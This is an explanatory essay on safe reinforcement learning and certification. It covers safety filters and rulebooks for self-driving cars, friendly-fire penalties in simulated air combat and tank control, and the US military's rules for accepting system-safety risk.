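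Nobody knows λ* during training, so many methods adjust the multiplier as they go, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within it. According to Hazra and colleagues, these methods tend to oscillate and violate the limit in practice, and are very sensitive to their settings. Hazra and colleagues instead give the learner a small bonus for staying inside the limit, which gradually turns into a penalty as the policy crosses it. The bonus levels off for very safe behaviour. Without this levelling off, in their example, a robot that has to reach a rock across a pond might stay so far from the water that it never gets there.

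### What a limit counts

A limit on the expected number of violations can permit behaviour that a limit on their probability would not. Suppose one tank kills one friendly soldier in every tenth battle and another kills ten in every hundredth. Both average 0.1 deaths per battle, so a limit of 0.1 on the expected number permits both. If the designer instead limits the chance of any friendly death in a battle to 1 per cent, only the second tank is acceptable. Under a limit on probability, once a tank has killed one soldier, further deaths in that battle don't count towards the limit. At equal values, a limit on the expected number is stricter, because the probability of at least one death can't exceed the average number of deaths.

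The designer can also limit the risk of each shot. If each shot may have at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting a friend, a tank that fires 20 such shots in a battle, with independent risks, has up to an 18 per cent chance of at least one hit. The limit therefore doesn't cap the total risk unless the number of shots is also restricted. It does, however, prevent a policy from saving up its allowed risk for a few dangerous shots. The policy in the table that fires in half of the B battles meets an average limit of 0.25, but each of those shots is certain to kill a soldier, so any per-shot limit below 100 per cent would forbid it.

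These differences disappear at zero, because if the expected number of hits is zero, so are the probability of a hit and the risk of every shot the tank takes. Above zero, the details of the formula also matter. Hazra and colleagues use a discounted cost, as is common in reinforcement learning, which gives later violations less weight. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a hit at step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as a hit at the start.

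### A heavier penalty in simulated air combat

Selmonaj and colleagues also tested how a heavier penalty for friendly fire affects combat results. They built a simulator in which two teams of fighter aircraft, loosely modelled on the French Rafale, fight within sight of each other. The battle is two-dimensional, with all aircraft at the same altitude, and the simulation assumes perfect information. An aircraft's cannon covers a cone in front of it and may destroy anything inside, including a teammate.

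The aircraft learned to fight by reinforcement learning. An aircraft earned between 1 and 2 points for shooting down an opponent, depending on its position and the ammunition it had used. It lost 2 points if it was destroyed, 2 if it shot down a partner and 5 if it left the map. The penalty for shooting down a partner therefore cancelled the reward for any one kill, but not always the reward for two. In the variant with "friendly punishment", an aircraft shot down by a partner lost another 2 points.

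Selmonaj and colleagues tested aircraft trained with and without the added penalty in 1,000 two-against-two battles, with scripted opponents that carried more ammunition. Training results had not clearly favoured either version. In the battles, aircraft trained with the penalty shot down fewer partners but had worse combat results. Every kind of event, including kills and losses, became slightly less frequent, while draws became notably more common. The researchers attribute this to more cautious behaviour. They conclude that accepting the risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and they kept the original reward.

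This is the closest thing to a direct experimental comparison for friendly fire, but it doesn't test an absolute rule. Both versions penalised the shooter and neither banned friendly fire, so the experiment compares two finite penalties. The added penalty also fell, unusually, on the aircraft that was hit. Each team had two aircraft of different types, and each type had its own policy, apart from one shared layer in the neural network. The shooter and its victim therefore always had different policies, and the added penalty mainly taught aircraft to stay out of their partner's line of fire. A heavier penalty on the shooter might have changed behaviour differently.

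How bad the result is depends on how one values a draw. The simulator recorded a draw if both teams had any aircraft left when time ran out, so some of the extra draws might have become wins in a longer battle. The more cautious aircraft were also destroyed slightly less often, and a commander short of pilots might prefer that to a few more victories.

The simulator leaves out much of what makes friendly fire a problem in reality. Its aircraft know where everyone is and never mistake a friend for an enemy. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a related team that moved to three dimensions, names imperfect situational awareness as one of the main difficulties of realistic air combat. If identification were uncertain, a cautious policy would probably have to give up more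 shots, but each of those shots would also carry a greater risk of killing a friend.

### Ranked rules in automated driving

Self-driving cars often face conflicts between rules. A car may have to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, or brake harder than is comfortable to avoid a cyclist. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a format for such cases, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a formula that scores how much an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. When the rules are ranked in a single line, outcomes are ordered like words in a dictionary, so a lower-ranking rule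 matters only if the outcomes tie on every higher-ranking one.

In this format, no situation counts as impossible. If every available outcome is terrible, the car should choose the least terrible one, so Censi and colleagues score violations by degree. If a rule records only whether the car exceeded 45 km/h, slowing down afterwards does not reduce the violation. They recommend measuring how long the car was above the limit, and perhaps by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake.

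One of their examples resembles the tank's dilemma. A car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook has one rule against collisions that are the car's fault and another against collisions that others cause. The first ranks higher, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. A designer could likewise give the tank one rule about soldiers it kills and another about soldiers the enemy kills, and choose their order, instead of leaving deaths caused by the enemy to the score.

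The ranking can leave the priority between two rules undefined, which leaves the choice between some outcomes to the engineers. A country could publish a basic rulebook, and a manufacturer could fill in the gaps. Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can add priorities where there were none, merge rules of equal rank or put a new rule at the bottom without reversing any existing preference between outcomes. Adding a new rule anywhere else might reverse one.

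*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses ranked rules to steer a car. In one example, avoiding collisions ranks first, staying in lane and obeying the speed limit share the middle rank, and comfort comes last. The software first looks for a route that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the comfort rule and tries again. Next it restores comfort and relaxes the lane and speed rules, then relaxes all three. It relaxes the rule against collisions only if all these attempts fail. Three ranks give at most eight combinations to try, and each further rank doubles that number. The software never relaxes the physical limits of the vehicle, such as its maximum braking.

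After using the ranking to decide which rules the car may break, the software uses finite penalties in the last step to help decide how far the car breaks them. It minimises a weighted sum of the violations together with a term that grows with steering and changes in acceleration. Higher-ranking rules have larger weights.

Ranked rules also change what counts as compliance. Xiao and colleagues describe a test that passes a rule-breaking route if the software cannot find a better one. They concede that the test is harsh, since it fails a route even if the alternative is only slightly better. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, adds a method for a car that can sense only its surroundings and applies a rule once it detects something the rule concerns. The original method assumes that the car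 has advance information about where all other road users will be.

### Approximating a ranking with weights

Solving a series of problems at every moment takes time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) describes a controller that solves just one and replans ten times a second. It sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers and weights violations by tier: safety (100,000,000), regulation (100,000), comfort (100) and efficiency (1). Only physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Even collisions and leaving the road carry very large penalties instead of being ruled out completely.

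Hajieghrary and colleagues stress that the weights don't guarantee the ranking, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. The controller also squares each violation, so small ones add very little penalty. A safety violation of about 0.03 units receives no larger a penalty than a regulatory violation of one unit, even though the safety rule has a thousand times the weight. An unsquared penalty with a large enough weight would enforce a rule exactly whenever that was possible, but the researchers chose squared penalties because they made the calculation more reliable.

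They tested the controller in 150 simulated traffic scenes built from recordings of real roads, and compared it with a replay of the human driver's actions. The controller complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules 93.6 per cent of the time, and the human 93.7 per cent. Two other controllers reached 91.8 and 91.5 per cent. The researchers then removed the ranking by giving all four tiers the same weight.

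| Weights of the four tiers | Compliance relative to the human driver, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100,000,000; 100,000; 100; 1 | −0.04 |
| 10,000 for every tier | −0.91 |
| 100,000,000 for every tier | −1.03 |

Making every rule equally strict gave the worst result of the three. A controller that treats a jolt as seriously as a collision has less freedom to brake or swerve. The differences are small, though, and in the average, better results on some rules, such as keeping a safe distance behind the car in front, offset losses on others. Compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points below the human's, and the car entered ground that vehicles cannot cross 2.9 points more often. These failures were concentrated in scenes where the car's path differed most from the human's.

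The controller records which rules it relaxes. It relaxed the rule to stay near the planned route in about 17 per cent of time steps, the rule about the road's edge in 4.9 per cent, the collision rule in 2.5 per cent and the speed limit in 1.6 per cent. Relaxing the collision rule means that the car cut into a safety buffer, not necessarily that it hit anything. These figures do not fully follow the order of the tiers, although Hajieghrary and colleagues think they do. The route rule and the speed limit share a tier, yet the controller relaxed both safety rules more often than the speed limit. How often it relaxes a rule depends on the rule's rank and on how often traffic makes the rule hard to follow.

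The study did not run the controller without its safety rules, so it doesn't show how much the rules reduced its progress. The researchers calculated that the human driver covered 93 per cent of the route, the controller 91 per cent and the simpler of the two alternatives 89 per cent. They recommend adding a measure of route coverage to any compliance score, to expose cars that merely stand still.

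## Separating the unavoidable cost of a rule from avoidable losses

When engineers add a safety rule and a controller's score falls, the rule itself may account for only part of the fall. The engineers may also have assumed that a car's brakes are weaker than they are, blocked harmless actions, or applied the rule to a controller trained without it. Better engineering could recover the points lost in these ways, but not the unavoidable loss, which is the gap between the best possible scores with and without the rule.

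An experiment does not measure that price directly, because it compares two trained policies, and either may fall short of the best of its kind. The measured drop equals

price of the rule + shortfall of the restricted policy − shortfall of the unrestricted policy.

In the invented close fight, the best possible score is 80 without the rule and 50 with it, so the rule unavoidably lowers the score by 30. Suppose training reaches 72 without the rule and 38 with it, falling short of the best possible scores by 8 and 12. The measured drop is then 34, which is 30 + 12 − 8. If training without the rule had reached only 45, the measured drop would have been 7, and the rule would have seemed to have little effect on performance. The restricted policy's shortfall of 12 includes any avoidable loss, but also ordinary training failures that would have occurred without a rule.

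Researchers can separate the sources of performance loss by changing one thing at a time. To measure the loss from an overcautious check, they can loosen the check and retrain the policy. To measure the loss from adding the check only after training, they can train one policy with the check and another without it, then compare how both perform with the check in place.

### How a safety filter works

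Much of the avoidable loss arises in the safety filter (also called a shield or runtime assurance), which checks each action a policy proposes and replaces those that could lead to a violation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a version known in control engineering as the simplex architecture. In this design, a verified base controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified controller is about to leave the region where the base controller can guarantee safety.

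A filter has to look further ahead than the next moment. A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no ordinary brakes can stop it in time. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, therefore start from the failures that must never happen and work back to the safe set, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The filter then handles each proposed action as follows:

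1. It works out which states the action could lead to.
2. If all of them lie in the safe set, it lets the action through.
3. If any of them lies outside, it substitutes a fallback action that keeps the system in the safe set.

By definition, every state in the safe set has at least one such fallback, so a system that starts in the set never has to leave it.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) works this out for a car on a single-lane highway. KeYmaera X is a program for proving theorems about systems that combine software with physical motion. The car's controller chooses an acceleration at least once every *T* seconds. When there is a car ahead, the controller checks whether its car could follow the proposed acceleration until the next decision, then brake and still stop short of the car in front. The check assumes that the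 car in front immediately brakes as hard as any car can, while the controlled car has only a guaranteed minimum of braking power. If the proposal fails the check, the controller falls back to braking. The paper proves that a car that starts where this fallback still works will never hit the car in front, however long the trip.

### Weaker brakes and a larger forbidden region

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its controller makes one decision per second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The table gives the smallest gap at which each action is still safe, first for the car's actual brakes and then for the weaker brakes its engineers might assume.

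| Action for the next second | Real brakes, 8 m/s² | Assumed brakes, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 25 m | 40 m |
| Hold the speed | 20 + 25 = 45 m | 20 + 40 = 60 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 22.5 + 39.1 = 61.6 m | 22.5 + 62.5 = 85 m |

At a gap of 50 metres, this car could safely hold its speed for another second, but a filter that assumes the weaker brakes makes it slow down. The difference between the two stopping distances grows with the square of the speed, from 15 metres at 20 metres per second to about 34 metres at 30.

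Whether this loss is avoidable depends on what the engineers can know. If the road may be wet and they can guarantee only 5 m/s² of braking, an absolute rule against collisions requires the larger gap, and the lost time is unavoidable. If the car could measure its grip, the extra 15 metres would be avoidable on a dry road. Overestimating the braking is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the engineers assume 8 m/s² and the brakes deliver 5, the filter lets the car hold its speed at 50 metres from the obstacle. One second later the car has 30 metres left but needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

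In traffic, the filter uses a second pessimistic assumption, that the car behind brakes less sharply than the car in front. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the assumed braking rates are 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, their stopping distances are 40 and 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs an extra 15 metres of gap even if both brake at the same instant. Knowing that the two cars had equal brakes would remove those 15 metres.

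A filter can also block safe actions because its check is crude. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (August 2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues point out that a car that brakes for anything in a fixed box ahead will brake needlessly for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. Their filter reacts only to obstacles in a corridor around the car's planned path, and it narrows the corridor when that path leads around the obstacle. Könighofer and colleagues describe a similar problem in large environments, where engineers simplify the model to make the safety calculation feasible. The results can be so imprecise that the filter keeps the learner from finding its best policy.

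### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not cause any avoidable loss at all, provided it is permissive enough. Their theorem requires a "perfect" filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the safe set. It always puts out a safe action, and it never changes an action that was already safe. The theorem has three parts:

- Training is safe from the start, whatever the learner proposes.
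- A learning method that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, because the learner can treat the filter as a fixed feature of its environment.
- If training comes within *ε* of the best score possible with the filter, the resulting policy, run through the same filter, is within *ε* of the best safe policy.

The last part follows from the two conditions. The learner cannot beat the best safe policy because the filter outputs only safe actions, and it can match that policy because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged.

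The comparison is therefore with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. In the close fight, a tank that trained behind a perfect filter would approach 50 points, the best score that obeys the rule, and could not gain the other 30 without breaking it. The theorem is compatible with a rule that lowers the best achievable score, but the paper's wording makes this easy to miss. Its abstract states that filtering "does not degrade asymptotic performance", and its conclusion presents the result as ending the misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. The paper is right that the limit is not inevitable, since some rules leave the best achievable score unchanged, but the theorem does not identify those rules.

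A filter can block safe actions without lowering the best achievable score if at least one of the best safe policies never uses them. But if it blocks an action that all of those policies need, training can't recover the lost points. For example, a filter that made the tank keep the double distance would permanently cap its score at 35 points.

The theorem also has conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The environment must not change over time, training must start inside the safe set, and an action counts as safe only if it has no chance of leaving that set. On a real battlefield, this last condition would rule out nearly every shot. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

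They tested the idea with a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to drive to a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to circle as fast as possible along a ring inside a wall. A perfect filter is too hard to compute for tasks of this size, so they trained neural networks to approximate one and built two filters from them. One filter used a network to judge whether the car was still in a safe state. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could come safely to rest.

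The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Final scores with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the ring, the simulating filter led to a significantly higher score and faster learning, probably because the car spent less of its training crashing into the wall.

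These results are good evidence that a filter need not hinder learning, but they are little help in estimating how much a rule unavoidably reduces performance. The main comparison policy was effectively restricted too, because a violation ended its episode and it lost all later reward. The rule also conflicted little with the score in these tasks. The ring lies inside the wall, and the shortest way to the goal often misses the pillars, so the best policies probably obey the rule anyway.

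### Policies that trained without their filter

A policy and a filter can work against each other. A car's policy might accelerate whenever the filter permits, bringing the car too close to a slower one. The filter then overrides the policy and brakes hard, after which the policy accelerates again. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of such "chattering" in policies that don't account for the filter. Training with the filter in place addresses this, even if the policy is given no information about the filter, because the score then reflects what the car did after each override. If jerking lowers the score, a policy that settles at a steady distance will do better.

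Researchers add a safety filter to many policies only after training. In the StarCraft II study, the researchers adjusted the tank by hand while the marines kept their old tactics. Prebet and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in a highway simulator before checking it against their proven conditions. The verification software found 14,917 input regions where the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. During training, other cars had rarely braked hard, and the network's own car had always had full braking power.

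The researchers then ran 1,000 drives in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the controlled car could brake no harder than its guaranteed minimum.

| Controller | Average reward | Drives that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Network, with the fallback in place of unsafe actions | 16.47 | 0% |
| Network, limited to its most probable safe action | 16.47 | 0% |

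The filters tripled the reward because the network alone was far from the best policy for these conditions. According to Prebet and colleagues, the version that picks among safe actions also matched the best reward in normal traffic. That version left the speed alone in 6.3 per cent of time steps and the version with the fallback never did, but this difference did not affect the average reward in the emergency-stop drives.

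Retraining narrowed the gap but did not close it. A second network, trained in traffic where other cars often braked suddenly, did not crash in 1,000 test drives with emergency stops, and its average reward was 16.08. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from them produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic, even though the test results look as good as a filter's. A few of the crashes happened while the car was braking and were caused by the simulator's coarse time steps.

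The filter's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of its model. In the simulator's original settings, "brake" only lowered the target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. A filter built on the assumption that "brake" always slows the car would have approved this acceleration. Prebet and colleagues changed the settings before training their networks.

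Könighofer and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a policy trains with a filter and later runs without it. Their 2022 paper extends earlier work in which they built a shield for a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. While a snake moved along a corridor, the shield calculated the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps and then allowed only the safest turns at the crossing. A simple learner that trained and played with the shield won 96 of 100 games, and one that trained without it won 54. The paper does not make clear whether the second learner played its test games with the shield, so the difference could come from better training, protection during play, or both. Because a player lost 100 points for losing a game, the scoring already discouraged collisions, and the rule probably reduced performance only slightly.

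When Könighofer and colleagues moved to neural networks, most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies that had never had one. Because the shield blocks certain moves, the learner never loses points for them and does not learn to avoid them. Deducting points for each blocked move did not solve the problem. They concluded that a policy trained with a shield also needs one when it is used.

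Patiño Idarraga and colleagues recently tested a guard that filters the commands of TFv6, a leading neural driving system that trained without it. They left TFv6's network unchanged. The guard enforces five rules, on obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five. They tested it on 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard on the same road, but one showed it with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones.

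| Measure | Familiar scenes, without → with guard | Unfamiliar scenes, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (progress, reduced for each infraction) | 90.2 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.0 |
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |

On familiar roads, where TFv6 already drove well, the guard mostly hindered it. On unfamiliar roads, the guard prevented more failures than it caused. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0 per cent of routes, up from 72.3 per cent, and ran out of time more often. The size of the measured benefit therefore depends on the score used. The driving score barely changed because it penalises both collisions and stalled routes, while the number of clean routes rose by 15 per cent.

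Some of the added delay came from conflict between TFv6 and the guard. When TFv6 planned a route into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan another route. Retraining TFv6 with the guard might recover part of this loss, but the researchers did not try it. They took the scores for TFv6 without the guard from a public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version themselves, so small differences between the two sets of scores may have causes other than the guard.

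### Caution in the wrong places

Training can make a learner overcautious even if no filter blocks its actions. Many learners use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how many violations an action will lead to, and training turns this estimate into a penalty. Because an estimate that is too low is dangerous, some designers push all the estimates upwards. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this can leave the learner unable to tell which direction is safer, because if the critic rates almost every position as dangerous, moving away from a hazard hardly improves the rating.

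Their critic adds caution mainly where its estimates are uncertain, and doubles the added amount where it predicts above-average harm. They compared it with other methods on six simulated tasks. One of the harder tasks, in which a car has to press buttons among hazards, illustrates the trade-off.

| Method | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 7.51 ± 0.67 | 10.30 ± 3.32 |
| Standard critic | 2.48 ± 3.32 | 4.04 ± 4.46 |
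| Critic with caution everywhere | 6.45 ± 2.44 | 6.49 ± 3.19 |
| Critic with caution where uncertain | 7.69 ± 0.62 | 6.32 ± 2.23 |

The new critic earned 1.24 points more than the uniformly cautious one at about the same violation cost. If the difference is real, the cautious critic's lower score was an avoidable loss, because the rule was the same for both. But the difference is well within the spread of the results, as are several others in the study. Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer violations. That is roughly true for the two button tasks when compared with a learner that has no critic, but in a task of driving to a goal among many hazards, the reduction was only about 6 per cent. The limit for the task in the table appears to have been 5, so even the new method exceeded it on average.

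### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

Researchers want a single number to rank methods that trade reward against violations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) divides the percentage fall in violations by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to a learner that ignores safety. The paper uses this ratio to evaluate SafeQIL, a method that learns safe behaviour from 40 human demonstrations without being told the rule. In a navigation task, SafeQIL cut violations by 30.4 per cent and reward by 80.8 per cent, for a ratio of 0.38, the best of the methods compared.

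The human demonstrators averaged 11.39 points with no violations, while SafeQIL averaged 5.27 and still had a violation cost of 34.22. A safe policy worth about 11 points therefore exists, so at least 6 of the 22 points that SafeQIL lost relative to the unrestricted learner were avoidable under the rules the humans obeyed. A low ratio can thus result from a weak training method rather than from a rule that severely limits performance.

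The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 points to every policy's total would not change the policies' behavior, but it would raise SafeQIL's ratio from 0.38 to 0.51. The ratio is also misleading when safety doesn't reduce reward. In an object-pushing task, the human demonstrators scored 7.46 without violations, while the unrestricted learner scored 1.50 with a violation cost of 245. The humans did better on both reward and safety, yet their ratio would be about −0.25, lower than that of any method in the comparison.

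A method can have a high ratio of violations cut to reward lost and still not be very safe. In the pushing task, one rival method cut violations by 27 per cent and reward by 23 per cent, for a ratio of 1.16. SafeQIL cut violations by 77 per cent but lost far more reward, so its ratio was 0.54. The rival method's violation cost was still 179, too high for anyone who needs few violations. The ratio tends to be higher for mild restrictions because the first violations to go are often those that can be prevented with the least loss of reward.

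Above all, the ratio does not account for how bad a violation is. Giving up 1 per cent of reward to prevent 1 per cent of violations may be worthwhile if each violation kills someone, but not if each one scratches a bumper. That judgement has to come from outside the experiment. Someone who considers a rule absolute will reject any trade between reward and violations, and accept only methods that eliminate violations. These methods all score 100 per cent on safety, so they can be compared only on reward.

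## Why certification asks for compliance at the expense of performance

Experiments alone cannot settle how much performance a machine should give up for safety. For aircraft and weapons, certification authorities make much of that decision. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* defends the tank's ban on friendly splash damage partly by arguing that engineers must meet strict standards before anyone can deploy and trust a control system, even though those standards may slow it down or weaken it. The paper does not name a standard that has this effect.

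The full argument has five premises:

1. An authority needs a claim that it can check over a stated range of conditions.
2. A high average score does not rule out a rare disaster.
3. Engineers can prove or audit compliance with a specification.
4. The score leaves out things that matter.
5. Commanders, crews and the public must be able to predict what the system will do and know who is responsible for it.

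The authority should therefore require compliance with a fixed specification, even if this lowers the score. These premises are a good argument for precise requirements, but a weaker one for absolute rules.

### Claims that an authority can check

A certification authority cannot watch every future battle or flight, so the applicant has to state what the system will do and under which conditions. The claim "the tank fights well" is too vague to check, but an outsider can test whether the tank holds fire whenever the predicted splash damage to a friend is above zero, even if they disagree with the designers about what fighting well means.

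But a checkable claim doesn't have to be an absolute rule. An authority could also check that the tank's side wins at least 90 per cent of a certain kind of battle, or that the tank kills a friend in fewer than one battle in a thousand. Any claim can fail outside its stated conditions. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that got past a tree in all 20 attempts in still air, but in only 11 of 20 in a wind of 9 metres per second.

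### What a clean test record shows

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose a controller scores 390 in an ordinary fight and −400 in a disaster that happens once in 3,000 fights. Its average is 389.7, almost the same as if the disasters never happened.

Counting failures is more informative, but showing that a failure is rare takes many runs. If a fixed system fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher rate would make it smaller still. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

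| Runs without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The StarCraft II controller trained for 9,000 fights, but those fights don't justify even the bound of 1 in 3,000. Training kept changing the controllers, and each candidate fought three times per generation, so the best one may have fought as few as three times in its final form. The fights were also all the same battle, and the bound applies only to conditions like those tested.

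Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) argue in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* that retraining a model can in effect produce a new one, which needs a new certificate if its use is safety-critical.

Civil aviation has a far stricter target. European and US regulators expect a catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane's systems to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure. Modest claims about performance are much easier to test. Winning 29 battles in a row is enough to show, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that the tank wins at least 90 per cent of such battles.

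Aircraft engineers get around this problem partly through redundancy. If two independent channels each fail once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. Two copies of one learned policy would not give this protection, because they would make the same mistake on the same input.

Verification can find controller errors that tests miss. For the retrained highway network in the previous section, 1,000 crash-free drives put the upper bound on the crash rate at about 3 in 1,000 for such drives, and verification still found unsafe inputs. But a proof about the controller doesn't cover its sensors. To show by testing that the tank's sensors overlook a friendly soldier less than once in a million times, engineers would need about 3 million checks without a miss.

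### Proofs and audits

Once engineers have a written specification, software can search every input for a violation, and an independent auditor can repeat the search. But engineers usually cannot prove that a controller has reached the best possible score, because nobody knows what that score is in a complicated battle.

However, designers can also prove compliance with a milder rule. In the StarCraft II study, the verification software proved compliance with the milder tank firing specification as conclusively as with the total ban. If an authority only needs a proof, designers can provide one for the rule that lowers performance less.

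A total ban still has an advantage for the auditor because it depends on a single input, the predicted splash damage to friends. The milder rule also depends on the health of the weakest soldier in the blast and on the controller's own rating of the shot. Each extra input can introduce sensor or design errors.

### What the score leaves out

A fixed rule can protect something that the designers forgot to put in the score or did not know how to value. To write a rule against friendly fire, the tank's designers only need to know that it is worse than the score implies. But they can't tell whether preventing it is worth the lost performance unless they know how much worse it is.

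People write specifications too, and can leave harms out of them, as the tank's ban leaves out deaths that the enemy causes. Authorities also revise their lists of harms. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 change to the US military's system safety standard that added harm to civilians from military operations. The plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive yield. These features let an operator limit harm in a particular situation without a rule written in advance to fit every situation.

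### Predictability and responsibility

Soldiers beside an armed machine need to know when it will fire. They can easily remember a total ban. To predict a shot under the milder specification, a marine would have to know his own health, the health of everyone near him and the controller's estimate of how effective the shot would be.

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, civil aviation's certification rules also focus heavily on whether people can predict and explain a system's behaviour, while reinforcement learning often finds actions that nobody expected. US military policy makes commanders and operators answerable for how they use autonomous weapons. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that they must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement, which is hard to do if they don't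 know how the weapon will behave.

Enemy troops can also exploit predictability. If they learn that the tank never fires near its own side, they can stay close to its soldiers. A ban doesn't settle who is responsible, either. If the tank holds its fire and the enemy kills the soldiers around it, someone still chose the rule that stopped it from firing. The US military relies on signed decisions to accept known risks, which may assign responsibility more clearly than a ban does.

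### Risk acceptance in the US military

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out how military programmes should handle hazards. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. An accident that could kill someone is rated "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories.

The table shows how the standard rates a possible death at each level of probability. The last column follows acquisition policy from November 2013, as reproduced in a National Defense Industrial Association briefing (NDIA, 2014).

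| Probability of a death | Risk level | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The acquisition executive of the service or agency |
| Remote (unlikely but possible in the life of an item) | Serious | A programme executive officer |
| Improbable (generally less than one in a million) | Medium | The programme manager |
| Eliminated (the accident cannot occur) | None | Nobody needs to |

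The standard therefore sets no upper limit on the risk that officials may accept. It defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further measures. Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk as far as possible "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". This allows a programme to leave some risk in place because removing it would weaken the weapon too much.

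The standard does fix the procedure. A programme must record each hazard, and the right official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. For high and serious risks, a user representative must also formally agree. According to Hales, a joint working group considered 31 outside standards as possible replacements and found only one that seemed viable. The group rejected that candidate too, partly because it did not require approval before people were exposed.

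Air Force instructions show that officials do accept serious risks. The Department of the Air Force (2023) told one of its centres to maintain a database of the high and serious risks that officials had accepted. Rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, let its commander accept a high risk without consulting anyone outside the centre. The safety offices above the commander are told within five working days afterwards (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

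Those rules still use the 2012 standard with its 2023 change. A commercial catalogue lists this version as current under the title *Standard Practice System Safety* (Department of the Air Force, 2023). A replacement, MIL-STD-882F, has been in preparation for some time. By 2024 a technical group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard, according to a later NDIA briefing.

Under the standard, the tank's engineers would first consider a weapon without a blast, then a design change such as a smaller shell. A software ban on friendly splash damage would come third, as an engineered safety feature. Warnings, and then procedures and training, come last because they are the least effective.

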